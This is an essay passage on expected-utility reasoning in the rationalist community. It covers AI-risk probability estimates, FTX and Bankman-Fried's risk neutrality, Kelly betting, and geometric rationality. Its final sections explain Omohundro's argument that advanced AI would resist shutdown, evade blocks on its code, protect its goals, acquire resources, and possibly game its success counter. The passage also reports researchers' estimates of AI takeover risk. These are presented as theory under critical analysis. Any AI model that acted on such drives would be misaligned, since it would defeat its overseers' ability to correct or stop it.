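An estimate of how much a project reduces risk can be wrong about the direction of the effect as well as its size. In his 2012 post, Karnofsky argued that if the Singularity Institute's work affected the risk of extinction at all, it would probably increase that risk.

Karnofsky had three main objections. First, he thought an AI built to maximise a "Friendly" utility function would be extremely dangerous, with a chance of disaster above 90% even if 100 highly qualified people had checked the argument for its safety. Second, he thought the institute had neglected a safer kind of AI that works as a tool, much as Google Maps displays routes and leaves the choice to the driver. Third, he thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would not matter to how AI developed. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute,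 generally agreed that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct or had not received a clear written answer.

If Karnofsky was right, the size of the future was a reason not to donate. Suppose a donation has a one in 10^15 chance of preventing extinction and a two in 10^15 chance of causing it. With 10^30 lives at stake, the donation loses 10^15 lives on average. When the stakes are this large, even a tiny difference between the two chances determines whether donating does more good than harm, but knowing the stakes doesn't show which chance is larger.

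GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014) sets out Karnofsky's more general case against deciding by a single calculation. In sequence thinking, a person makes her best guess at each step of one model and accepts whatever follows. Karnofsky imagines her comparing a charity that vaccinates children with one whose research might help humanity settle space. She halves her estimate of the vaccine charity's value twice, leaving a quarter of it. She cuts her estimate for the space charity by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% in turn, leaving one part in 8,000. The space charity still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times as large, as it always will be with numbers like Bostrom's.

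In cluster thinking, she looks at the choice from several perspectives, such as expert opinion and the record of similar charities, and limits each one's influence according to its reliability. An uncertain argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising as global poverty gets no more weight than an uncertain argument that it is ten times as promising. The limit works much like a ceiling on utility, but Karnofsky justifies it by the unreliability of the argument and does not claim that additional lives matter less.

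Karnofsky's case is good where a conclusion depends on many uncertain steps. Robin Hanson once argued for cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, from ten propositions that he considered 50% to 80% likely. Together they have a probability of between 0.1% and 11%, but if the probability of even one is actually one in 100,000, that estimate is far too high. Karnofsky acknowledged that limiting the weight of each argument might lead a person to treat "this charity is better run" as equal to "that charity's goal is 200 billion times as important". He also gave no formula for setting the limits. He recommended sequence thinking for finding neglected ideas and cluster thinking for deciding whether to act on them, so an unfamiliar argument can gain weight as better evidence arrives.

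### Is the probability of catastrophe tiny?

Yudkowsky responded to the comparison with Pascal in *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009). He wrote that the wager fails because the probability is minute and other, equally unlikely gods would punish the same belief, not because the payoff is large. He complained that people hear of a large payoff, infer that the argument is meant to work even for a tiny probability, and conclude that the probability must be tiny. His examples were cryonics and the possibility that physics allows life to continue forever, but the same reasoning applies to AI.

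He also rejected the argument that Karnofsky kept hearing. His essay *Being Half-Rational About Pascal’s Wager is Even Worse* warns that anyone who plans her life around a one-in-10,000 chance of a huge payoff is almost certain to fail, unless she has underestimated the chance. He recalls that when the physicist Leo Szilard tried to interest Enrico Fermi in nuclear chain reactions, Fermi called them a remote possibility and, when pressed, put the chance at 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it means we may die of it.

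Several people close to the technology now give numbers in Fermi's range or above. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his post, which followed the resignation of his colleague Jacob Coxon. According to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*, Hubinger considered the risk from existing models low but worried about future systems that could improve themselves. Fortune (2026) reported that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said the company's more senior employees were more concerned. In November 2026 Forbes Australia reported that Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, had said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI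 takeover within the next three years. People might survive a takeover, so his statement is not directly comparable to Hubinger's.

Other forecasters have been much less worried. *The Case FOR AI Existential Risk* lists a 0.38% estimate from superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, in a forecasting tournament. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer for human extinction or severe disempowerment was 5% and the mean was 14.4%, so a minority must have given very high answers. Both results predate the systems that alarmed Hubinger.

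All these numbers are personal judgements, and people who already fear AI are more likely to take jobs in AI safety. Nick Szabo, who coined "Pascal's scams", argued that low probability estimates in such debates usually reflect poor information more than known odds. A sceptic may also say that 1% is not a modest default for a claim with little evidence behind it. But even 0.38% is about one chance in 260, or 30 million expected deaths among the eight billion people alive. None of the estimates given here is too low for the comparison with Pascal's wager to fail, so a sceptic has to argue that they are far too high.

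### One donor's share

The chance that a particular donor or researcher prevents a catastrophe is much smaller than the chance of the catastrophe. Suppose a $10 billion research programme would lower extinction risk from 10% to 9.9%. Someone who gives $1,000 pays for one ten-millionth of the programme, so her gift lowers the risk by one in ten billion.

In a comment on a GiveWell post (2010), the philosopher Nick Beckstead said that one donor's chance of making a difference is small in large part because donors face a collective action problem, in which their contributions matter together though each hardly matters alone. If every donor ignored her share because it was so small, they would pass up a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving everyone alive. Voters in a national election face a similar problem. Beckstead's defence does not help if the whole programme has only a minute chance of working.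 Yudkowsky agreed, saying that the reasoning would be a Pascal's wager only if the entire route to a good outcome had a tiny probability.

The researcher Anna Salamon tried to estimate that larger probability in a talk at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. She multiplied an 80% chance that people eventually build advanced AI, an 80% chance that it kills everyone if it has no safeguards, a 40% chance that people develop safeguards, and a 30% chance that current work is the reason they succeed. The result was just under 8%. According to *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, she estimated that research on AI risk would save eight existing lives per dollar.

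Yudkowsky thought 30% was arguably too low, because so little work on the problem had existed before the institute began. Karnofsky's objections imply a number near zero, or a negative effect. Neither could point to a record of similar efforts. Far more people were worried about AI by 2026, but this does not show that anyone's research reduces the danger. Hubinger wrote in the same post that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

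### The argument without astronomical stakes

The case for working on AI risk can leave out future generations. Suppose the same $10 billion programme removes one hundredth of the risk, whatever the risk is. If the risk is 10%, the programme saves, on average, eight million of the eight billion people now alive, at $1,250 each. In Yudkowsky's comparison with the bone marrow transplant, mosquito nets cost about $3,500 for each child saved. AI research is therefore the better purchase at a risk of 10%, and still is at 5%, where each life costs $2,500. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, each life costs about $33,000, and the nets are far better. If the programme removed a tenth of the risk instead, the cost at 0.38% would fall to about $3,300 per life, nearly the same as for the nets.

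Asteroid tracking shows how much the argument depends on the probability of disaster. The 2013 reply to Karnofsky estimates a one-in-a-million chance per century of an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs, and a cost of about $100 million for tracking the dangerous asteroids. That is roughly $10,000 per life saved, counting only people alive today, or ten times the assumed cost of saving a life through international aid. Asteroid tracking therefore needs some credit for protecting future generations to compete with aid. AI safety research may compete without that credit if the risk is anywhere near Hubinger's estimate and the research can reduce it.

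*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* makes a still more modest argument. If there is even a 1% chance that people will develop a technology within a decade that humanity might not survive, the danger deserves urgent investigation and some precautions. This is hard to dispute, but it is a stronger reason to look for effective work than to support any particular organisation that claims to be doing it.

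Leaving out future generations changes the advice about speed. Bostrom noted that someone who cares mainly about existing people must weigh the risk of catastrophe against the chance that new technology arrives in time to save them from old age. About 57 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent nearly all of those deaths as soon as it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, a year's delay would be justified only if it lowered the risk of extinction by at least 0.7 percentage points. In Bostrom's original calculation, which included future generations, a reduction of one percentage point justified a delay of ten million years.

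## What members accepted and what they did with it

About three in five people who answer LessWrong's surveys call themselves consequentialists, meaning that they judge actions by their results. Members have run these surveys in most years since 2009. Respondents choose between consequentialism, deontology (which judges actions by rules and duties), virtue ethics (which starts from good character) and a few other answers. As *2022 Survey Results* and the figures for three other years show, the shares have hardly moved:

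| Survey | Respondents | Consequentialism | Virtue ethics | Deontology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1,195 | 63% | 14% | 4% |
| 2022 | 186 | 62% | 14% | 6% |
| 2023 | 558 | 64% | 16% | 5% |
| 2024 | 279 | 62% | 15% | 8% |

Professional philosophers are much more divided. *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, covered 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 37% accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, 32% deontology and 31% consequentialism, though they could endorse more than one view. Consequentialism is therefore about twice as common among LessWrong's respondents as among these philosophers.

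But a consequentialist need not accept expected-utility theory or "shut up and multiply". Two other survey questions bear more directly on that slogan. In 2012, 636 people gave both their moral theory and a definite choice between torture and dust specks. Among the consequentialists, 45% chose torture, compared with 14% of virtue ethicists and 11% of the few deontologists. Most of the consequentialists therefore rejected torture, which was Yudkowsky's answer. In 2023, 440 people rated how far they identified as risk-neutral on a scale from 1 to 7. Only 14% put themselves above the midpoint, and 63% put themselves below it. This is weaker evidence, because the question did not specify whether the risk was to money or lives, but it hardly suggests that members generally rank gambles by their average outcomes.

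The surveys describe committed members better than they describe the site's readers as a whole. The number of respondents fell from 3,083 in 2016 to 279 in 2024. In 2024, 92% were male at birth, the median age was 31, and more than half worked or studied in computing, including AI. About 41% had read all or nearly all of the Sequences, and 27% had written a post that the site's staff chose for its front page.

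### Were their own values coherent?

The organiser of the 2024 survey hid a loop of four questions in it, to look for the kind of inconsistency that a money pump exploits. The median respondent would:

- pay $20,000 for five extra points of IQ
- give up 0.65 of a point for a year's use of AI models such as ChatGPT
- value a month of LessWrong at 0.9 of a month of those models
- value a month's subscription to LessWrong at $5.

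The first three answers imply that a month of LessWrong is worth

$20,000 ÷ 5 × 0.65 ÷ 12 × 0.9 = $195

which is 39 times the direct answer. The medians come from different people, so the gap does not measure any one person's inconsistency. People may also have named a fair price for a website instead of what it was worth to them, and five points of IQ need not be worth five times as much as one. Still, one respondent who reached the last question wrote that some of their earlier answers had been "wildly inconsistent".

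The organiser also tried a version of the Linda problem. Half the respondents estimated the probability of each of two American policies separately, and the other half estimated the probability of both together. The average estimate for the two together was 25.9%, higher than the 23.1% for the less likely policy alone, though a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

There is also no clear evidence that reading the Sequences improves people's forecasts. The organiser scored 80 people's predictions from the 2023 survey on a scale where 0 is perfect and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. The average score was 0.213, and the average for the 35 people who had read all or nearly all of the Sequences was 0.212. The test had only a handful of questions and no comparison group from outside the community, so it could have missed a real benefit.

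### Charities, careers and guilt

Yudkowsky gave his main practical advice on charity in *Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately* (2009). "Fuzzies" are the warm feelings a donor gets from helping, and "utilons" are units of actual good. He argued that a gift meant to supply both will usually do badly at each. Suppose a woman has $1,000 to give, and mosquito nets save one life per $3,500. If she gives it all to a more touching charity that is half as effective, she saves 0.14 of a life on average. If she spends $50 helping a neighbour and $950 on nets, she gets her warm feeling and saves 0.27 of a life on average.

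The advice is about where to give. Yudkowsky took the amount a person wanted to donate as given, and for most members that amount was modest. In 2024 the median respondent had given $300 to charity in the past year, while the median income was $65,000. A quarter of those who answered had given $5,000 or more.

About 61% of both consequentialists and others donated something in 2012. Consequentialists were more likely to give at least $1,000 (12.5% against 7.7%) and to give to the Singularity Institute or the Center for Applied Rationality (15.1% against 5.6%). The last difference shrank when a member analysing the data allowed for how involved people were in LessWrong. People who spent more time in the community were more likely both to be consequentialists and to fund its institutions, so consequentialism may not have caused the giving.

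Some people applied the same reasoning to their careers. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit named after the number of hours in a typical career, advises people on which jobs would do the most good. It helped popularise "earning to give", which means taking a highly paid job to donate much of the income.

A person who takes the calculation seriously can always find another hour or dollar that would do more good elsewhere, and several writers tried to stop this thought from making people miserable. In his series *Replacing Guilt*, Nate Soares argued that guilt is a poor source of lasting motivation. The calculation can also favour rest, but only as a way to do more work. Someone who works 45 hours a week for ten years puts in 22,500 hours, compared with about 3,500 for someone who works 70 hours a week and collapses after a year.

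Julia Wise, who worked on the welfare of the effective altruism community, offered a less demanding answer in *You Have More Than One Goal, and That's Fine* (2019). She said that people may want things besides doing the most good, and need not justify every purchase by its effect on the world. Expected-utility theory allows this, because it places no limits on what a person wants.

### Doubling the Earth

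Sam Bankman-Fried was the best-known person to earn in order to give. He founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and the trading firm Alameda Research, and pledged much of his fortune to effective altruist causes. In January 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed him for *Conversations with Tyler* ("Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism," Ep. 145). Bankman-Fried agreed that he was a fairly pure utilitarian and said he felt "very strongly" that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare.

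Cowen then proposed a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything. He asked whether Bankman-Fried would play, and keep playing, double or nothing. If each Earth is worth the same, one round multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. After 20 rounds:

average = 1.02^20 ≈ 1.49 Earths

chance that anything is left = 0.51^20 ≈ 1 in 700,000

If anything is left, there are 2^20, or about a million, Earths. That remote possibility accounts for the whole average.

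In the official transcript, Bankman-Fried checks that the two Earths could not interact, questions how anyone could know the odds, and then agrees to "take the pure hypothetical". When Cowen objects that repeated play would leave nothing, Bankman-Fried replies that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence". He never plainly says that he would keep playing, but he defends the game, and his risk neutrality implies that he should play. *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (2024), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, reproduces the same exchange. Many people have reported that he simply said yes, and Elm Wealth (2026), an investment firm, quotes him as answering "Yeah", but that word appears in neither the transcript nor the post's excerpt.

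His first caveat matters because playing even one round is worthwhile only if two Earths are worth more than 1.96 times as much as one (1 ÷ 0.51). Someone who thinks a second Earth would add only 95% as much value as the first should refuse to play. If people from the first Earth would eventually have settled the second one anyway, as Bankman-Fried suggested, copying it adds less than its full value. The case for playing therefore depends on the same moral premise as "shut up and multiply".

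### The argument over FTX

FTX collapsed in November 2022, when customers tried to withdraw their deposits and the exchange could not pay them. It had secretly passed billions of dollars of their money to Alameda. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison the following March.

In an opinion piece for Fortune (2022), the consultant Gleb Tsipursky blamed the collapse on the philosophy that Bankman-Fried had described to Cowen. The trial produced better evidence. Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda and pleaded guilty, testified that Bankman-Fried thought utilitarians could not justify rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal", and that the only rule that mattered was to maximise utility. She also said he would accept a coin toss that could destroy the world if winning made the world more than twice as good. Ellison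 had shared some of this attitude. A blog attributed to her endorsed "double-or-nothing coin flips and high leverage" (investing with large amounts of borrowed money).

Defenders of the community reply that Bankman-Fried's fraud broke the community's own rules. In 2008, Yudkowsky had told people not to cheat for the greater good even when their calculations favoured cheating. On 17 November 2022, 80,000 Hours added a note to its interview with Bankman-Fried, saying it no longer endorsed him as a positive example of an ambitious, high-impact career.

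This reply is right about what the community's leading writers recommended, but the norm may still have played a part. If Ellison's account is accurate, Bankman-Fried knew the usual arguments for such rules and rejected them. He did find rules useful in other matters. He told Cowen that he ate no meat, although he had no objection to meat from happy animals, because deciding at every meal took too much effort.

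The evidence that the norm influenced Bankman-Fried is strongest for the size of the risks he took. He said in advance that he was risk-neutral, explained why, and then ran his companies with very little margin for error. Its influence on the theft is harder to establish. People with no interest in moral philosophy also take clients' money to cover losses, often hoping to repay it before anyone notices. Ellison's testimony makes it plausible that utilitarian reasoning helped Bankman-Fried excuse what he did, but nobody can know whether he would have been honest without it.

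Risk neutrality about one's own donations also doesn't justify gambling with other people's deposits. FTX's customers had not agreed to a bet on behalf of charity. The bet would have looked much worse in a calculation that included their losses and the damage to every cause connected with Bankman-Fried than in one that counted only the donations he hoped to make.

The collapse hurt the effective altruism movement. David Moss, Jamie E and Willem Sleegers (2024) found in *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* that members' average satisfaction with the community fell slightly, from 6.99 out of 10 just after the crisis to 6.77 around the start of 2024. Other controversies in between may have contributed to the fall.

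### Betting a fraction of one's wealth

Bankman-Fried's fall renewed members' interest in a more cautious rule for gamblers, which the physicist John Kelly published in 1956. A person who follows it stakes the fraction of her wealth that makes it grow fastest in the long run. On a bet that doubles the stake or loses it, that fraction is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. At 51%, she should stake

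0.51 − 0.49 = 2% of her wealth

Suppose she starts with $1,000 and plays 20 rounds. Staking 2% each time leaves her with $1,008 on average, and about $1,004 in a typical run. Staking everything each time leaves her with $1,486 on average, but she almost certainly ends with nothing. The Kelly bettor gives up most of the average gain to avoid ruin.

Her rule also fits within expected-utility theory, because she makes the same choices as someone whose utility is the logarithm of her wealth. But someone with a different utility function has no reason to follow the rule merely because it makes money grow fastest, and may not care about growth over hundreds of bets if she will make only a few.

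Bankman-Fried defended larger bets by arguing that a donor should not be as cautious as someone spending the money on herself. A rich man gains little from a tenth sports car, but a donor's tenth million dollars may buy almost as many mosquito nets as the first. According to Elm Wealth, he suggested in one interview that he might not stake everything, but would still invest far more than the usual 0.1% to 1%.

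The argument for boldness has some force for small donors. Suppose a cause's donors have $1 billion between them, and the value of their money to the cause is the logarithm of the total. A double-or-nothing bet with a 51% chance of winning then justifies staking 2% of the pool, or $20 million. A donor with $1 million could reasonably stake all of it, since losing it would barely reduce the total. But a donor who holds half the pool should stake only 4% of her fortune. 80,000 Hours had described Bankman-Fried as the largest single source of funding committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects, so the argument applied to him less than to almost any other donor.

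Kelly's rule is much less attractive when the stakes are lives. If a rescuer's utility is the logarithm of the number of people she saves, saving nobody is infinitely bad. She would rather save one person for certain than take a 99.9999% chance of saving a million. She can avoid this by counting everyone alive instead of only those she rescues, but a logarithm is almost a straight line over a few hundred lives out of eight billion, so she would then gamble on saving 500 people much as Yudkowsky recommended.

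### Geometric rationality

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a broader alternative in *Geometric Rationality* (2022), a series of posts on LessWrong. An ordinary average multiplies each value by its probability and adds the results. A geometric average raises each value to the power of its probability and multiplies the results:

G = x₁^p₁ × x₂^p₂ × …

In Cowen's game, G is 2^0.51 × 0^0.49 = 0 for playing and 1 for leaving the Earth alone, so a person who maximises G refuses to play. When the stakes are money, maximising G is the same as following Kelly's rule.

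Garrabrant also used geometric averages to share decisions fairly, whether between people or between the competing concerns of one person. Suppose a donor is 60% confident that charity A is the only one of two that does any good, and 40% confident that charity B is. Maximising the ordinary expected value means giving everything to A. If she instead maximises A's share to the power of 0.6 times B's share to the power of 0.4, she gives 60% of her money to A and 40% to B. The split lowers the expected share of her money that does good from 0.6 to

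0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

In return, some of her money certainly does good. She gives up about 13% of the expected benefit for that assurance.

Compromise between people can violate the independence axiom. Suppose Ann and Ben are planning a holiday. Ann values the mountains at 1 and the sea at 0, and Ben values them the other way round. If they rank options by multiplying their expected utilities, each destination scores 1 × 0 = 0, but tossing a coin to choose between them scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so they prefer the toss to either destination. Independence rules this out, because it requires a group that is indifferent between two options to be indifferent between either of them and a toss.

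Garrabrant accepted that his proposal conflicts with von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. The holiday example raises the same difficulty as Machina's example of the mother with one treat. Once the coin has come up for the mountains, Ben can ask for another toss, and Ann can refuse only by rejecting Gustafsson's separability premise.

A geometric average also needs a meaningful zero. Adding 10 to all of Ann's utilities can change the decision in Garrabrant's theory, though it changes nothing in von Neumann and Morgenstern's, so Ann and Ben must first agree on what counts as zero for each of them. They don't have to agree on a common scale, because doubling all of Ann's utilities doubles the score of every option and leaves the ranking unchanged. A utilitarian who adds up utilities needs a common scale but not an agreed zero.

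### High-demand groups

The most serious charge against the community's social life concerns a few small groups that took over their members' lives. Ozy Brennan, a writer in the community, investigated them in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), an essay in the magazine Asterisk, and counted perhaps half a dozen. The most notorious is the Zizians, a group around a blogger known as Ziz. Authorities and journalists have linked the group to six violent deaths.

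Brennan talked to people who had been in or near such groups and found several causes. Some newcomers had read the Sequences as a promise that they could learn to think far better than other people, and went looking for someone to teach them. Some groups cut their members off from outside friends and jobs. Others spent long hours examining one another's minds and had few practical tasks that could have exposed their mistakes. Members often believed that the fate of the world depended on their work.

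Only the last of these has much to do with expected utility. If a group's work might save billions of people, almost any sacrifice by a member, including sleep, savings and old friends, can look small. The norm could plausibly do harm in this way. But religious and political groups have made similar demands without calculating expected utility, and Brennan's interviews cannot separate the effect of the calculation from that of isolation or a domineering leader. To do that, a researcher would have to compare these groups with others that believed the stakes were just as high but did not become abusive.

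Such groups are also a small part of the community. In the 2024 survey, 65% of respondents did not attend LessWrong meetups and only 16% went regularly, so most of them know the community mainly through reading.

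## From a norm for people to a model of machines

Researchers used the mathematics of rational choice to specify machines well before LessWrong existed. Yudkowsky took part of his standard for human reasoning from that work and later used the same standard to predict how advanced AI would behave.

### Jaynes's robot and the rational agent

The physicist E. T. Jaynes explained probability by describing an imaginary robot. In *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science*, published in 2003, five years after his death, he asks what rules a designer should give a machine that judges how plausible statements are. The robot must represent plausibility by real numbers, and its judgements must agree roughly with common sense. It must also be consistent, so that different ways of reaching a conclusion all give the same answer. Building on a result by the physicist Richard Cox, Jaynes derives the ordinary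 rules of probability from these conditions.

Suppose the robot starts with odds of 1 to 4 that a suspect is guilty, then receives two independent clues. One clue is three times as likely if he is guilty as if he is innocent, and the other is twice as likely. Multiplying the starting odds by three and by two gives odds of 6 to 4, or a 60% chance of guilt, whichever clue the robot receives first.

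Jaynes used the robot to discuss how people ought to reason without arguing about how they actually reason. But a machine cannot choose what to do from probabilities alone, because it also needs some measure of how good each outcome would be.

In the standard AI textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig treated AI as the building of rational agents. Such an agent takes whichever action it can expect to do best by some performance measure, given what it has perceived and what it already knows. When results are uncertain and goals conflict, this becomes the rule of maximising expected utility. Russell and Norvig also warned designers to choose the measure carefully. If a robot vacuum cleaner gets points for the dirt it picks up, it can score well by dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again.

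Both books describe what a designer should aim for, much as the axioms describe what a person should aim for. Neither predicts that machines will become expected-utility maximisers if left alone.

### Yudkowsky's change of approach

Yudkowsky was trying to build an AI before he became interested in human biases, as he recounts in *My Bayesian Enlightenment* (2008). The essay begins with a puzzle about a mathematician with two children who remarks that at least one of her children is a boy. Many people say the chance of two boys is 1/3. Yudkowsky pointed out that a mother of one boy and one girl could just as easily have mentioned the girl. Two boys have a prior probability of 1/4, and a mixed pair whose mother mentions the boy has a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so the answer is 1/2. Someone told him this was the Bayesian answer, and he was astonished that there was any other kind.

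At that stage he regarded Bayes' theorem as one useful tool among many. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, his 2001 design proposal, has a single subsection on "Bayesian reinforcement" among many other components, including "programmer affirmations", "layered mistake detection", "wisdom tournaments" and a "flight recorder". It describes consistency as one of several qualities that people look for when choosing between moral beliefs, along with factual accuracy and a lack of obvious bias.

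Two sets of reading changed Yudkowsky's mind. A web page about behavioural economics led him to Tversky and Kahneman's work, where he saw psychologists using Bayesian reasoning as the gold standard. He then read Jaynes, who presented probability theory as a set of laws. A reasoner may have to approximate these laws to save effort, but will still do worse than one who follows them exactly. Yudkowsky decided that he could no longer build an AI from ideas that merely seemed good. He discarded his old theories and began studying probability and decision theory, hoping to extend them to machines that modify themselves.

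So the influence ran in both directions. A book about an imaginary robot and a body of research on human error changed how he thought about designing AI. He writes that he also began to draw more on probability theory and cognitive psychology when thinking about human rationality. He wrote this account years later, and he admits that he cannot remember whether he read Jaynes before or after he recognised his earlier mistakes. He also kept more of his 2001 design than he suggests, since ethical injunctions reappeared in his essays that same autumn.

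His new standard was to do something only if he understood it well enough to see that there was no other way to do it. This may be why he found theorems about expected utility so attractive, since they seem to show that only one way of choosing avoids mistakes.

### Omohundro's argument

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro turned the design standard into a prediction. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), published in a conference volume the next year, he argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will develop certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless designers counteract them. The word need not imply that the machine feels anything. Omohundro had some contact with the rationalists. He thanks Yudkowsky in the paper, and the Singularity Institute interviewed him in October 2007, according to his website, Self-Aware Systems (2009).

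His example is a robot built to play chess. In his *AGI-08 Talk*, given in Memphis in March 2008, he starts from a definition of an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. He says it does not matter whether engineers build it from neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Improving its own software would help the robot win every later game, so it will tend to improve itself. If its designers block access to its code, the block becomes one more problem to solve. If they give it an aversion to changing its code, it can build an improved helper instead.
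2. A careless change could alter its goals and spoil all its later play. It will therefore examine itself closely and state its goals explicitly, so that later versions keep pursuing them.
3. Goals conflict. A robot that plays both chess and checkers must divide its time between them, and a utility function can say how much each is worth.
4. Results are uncertain, since the robot cannot know in advance how much it will gain by studying a certain opening. It can weigh such options by their expected utility.
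5. A system that does not act as if it maximises expected utility can lose resources without getting anything it values in return. The robot will therefore correct itself until it does.

The argument depends mostly on the last step. Omohundro illustrates it with a traveller whose circular preferences among three cities waste time and fuel. Market competitors and rival species have an incentive to find such weaknesses. But markets and evolution create pressure to remove only the weaknesses that others already exploit. A machine that can inspect its own design could also remove those that nobody has found yet, provided the repair doesn't take too many resources.

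In the paper, Omohundro cites the research on human irrationality and blames gambling, drug addiction and financial bubbles on businesses that exploit it. The experiments that the rationalists used to show people their mistakes became part of an argument that machines would make fewer. He expects machines only to approximate the ideal, because calculating the expected utility of every action takes too much computation. He also expects them to move mostly toward that ideal, because the parts of a machine that already weigh consequences sensibly will try to extend their influence over the rest.

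Once the robot has a utility function, the other drives follow. It will protect that function, because a future version that valued something else would not play chess. Omohundro allows exceptions when the function refers to itself, when it takes up too much memory, and when changing it would make a threat believable. The robot will also resist being switched off, because it could not win any more games, and it will acquire computers, energy and materials, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more of them.

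Omohundro argues that such a system will also guard the way it measures success. He illustrates the danger with Eurisko, a learning program from 1976 that rated its own rules by how often they contributed to good results. One rule earned a very high rating only by finding highly rated rules and adding itself to the list of their sources. A chess robot could cheat in a similar way by raising its counter of games won. Omohundro thinks it would not do so if its goal were to win games, because it would predict that raising the counter wins none. If its goal were a high number on the counter, it would cheat. Even on his argument, then, whether a system guards its measure of success depends on how its designers define its goal.

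### From pizza to advanced AI

Yudkowsky defended the argument more fully in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), which contains his remark about expected utility as the obvious framework for both people and machines. Nearly all the essay's examples are about people. In the first, a diner with circular preferences among three pizza toppings pays a penny to change her slice and ends up with the one she started with.

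The next example is about Robert, a hospital administrator in a psychology experiment published in 2000. He can spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on the hospital's other needs. Most participants were angry that he would even consider the question. Yudkowsky gives him a budget of $100 million and other options, including a dialysis machine that costs $100,000 and saves three lives.

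If Robert pays $1 million for the liver while turning down ten such machines, he saves one life with money that could have saved 30. If he wants only to save as many lives as possible, his choices must look as if he had put a consistent price on a life, apart from complications with options too large for his remaining budget. He doesn't need to care about money or have any price in mind.

Robert might also value a child more than an elderly patient. Yudkowsky shows that this does not free him from consistency, using a trader called Alice who starts with eight apples and one orange:

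| Trade | Apples | Oranges |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 1 |
| Gives 8 apples for 2 oranges | 0 | 3 |
| Gives 1 orange for 2 apples | 2 | 2 |
| Gives 1 orange for 3 apples | 5 | 1 |

Whatever an orange is worth to her, she has lost three apples for nothing. If Robert traded old patients for young ones at inconsistent rates, he would lose lives in the same way.

Yudkowsky adds that valuing all lives equally is utilitarianism, which he calls a separate philosophy. He is more careful here than when he claimed earlier that anyone who refuses to trade hiccups against a shark attack is incoherent.

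A similar argument applies to probabilities. Suppose someone gives a coin a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails. She values an offer of 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 on tails at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples. She will therefore trade a whole apple for it, although she is certain to get back only 0.8. The essay then repeats the scheme with the Allais switch, using larger prizes.

Yudkowsky cautiously concludes from these cases that an advanced AI would look from outside, at least approximately, like an expected-utility maximiser. He accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but argues that if a mistake is too hard for a very capable machine to avoid, people will probably not notice it either.

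That answer does more to protect the model from refutation than to help anyone make predictions. A beginner who can't find a bad move in a chess master's play can still reasonably expect the master to win, because the beginner knows the master is trying to win. Someone who saw an AI make no visible mistakes would still need to know what it was trying to achieve to predict the outcome.

The essay also proves less than its title suggests. Yudkowsky says in a footnote that his examples are intuitive reasons to think a theorem ought to exist, not proofs. He believes the real argument is the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, but says he does not know how to reduce it to a simple demonstration.

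### The inference in premises

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets out a version of this argument to test it. With one assumption made explicit, the inference is:

1. An advanced AI will have preferences, at least in the sense that its choices consistently favour some outcomes over others.
2. If its preferences violate any of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, someone can offer it a series of trades that leaves it worse off for certain.
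3. An advanced AI will not be open to such losses, because its designers, its own corrections, or training and competition will have removed the weakness.
4. An agent that satisfies the axioms chooses as if it were maximising expected utility.
5. Therefore an advanced AI will choose as if it were maximising expected utility.
6. Knowing this helps people predict what it will do.

Premise 4 is the theorem, and nobody disputes it. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects to applying even premise 1 to Omohundro's robot. It argues that a chess program searches through board positions and its goal has no meaning outside them, so it cannot prefer a world in which nobody unplugs it. This is right about ordinary chess programs. But it gives little reassurance about AI agents that browse the web and write and run code, because their options already include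 actions in the outside world.

### Does incoherence lead to a sure loss?

The expected-utility theorem does not itself establish premise 2, although Omohundro says it does. The theorem connects four axioms to a utility function and does not involve trades or losses. The philosopher Elliott Thornley makes this point in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He reviews the theorems usually cited and finds none stating that agents who do not maximise expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies, meaning ones that do worse than some available alternative whatever happens. The link to losses has to come from separate money-pump arguments, which need their own premises, such as the separability premise in the Allais case.

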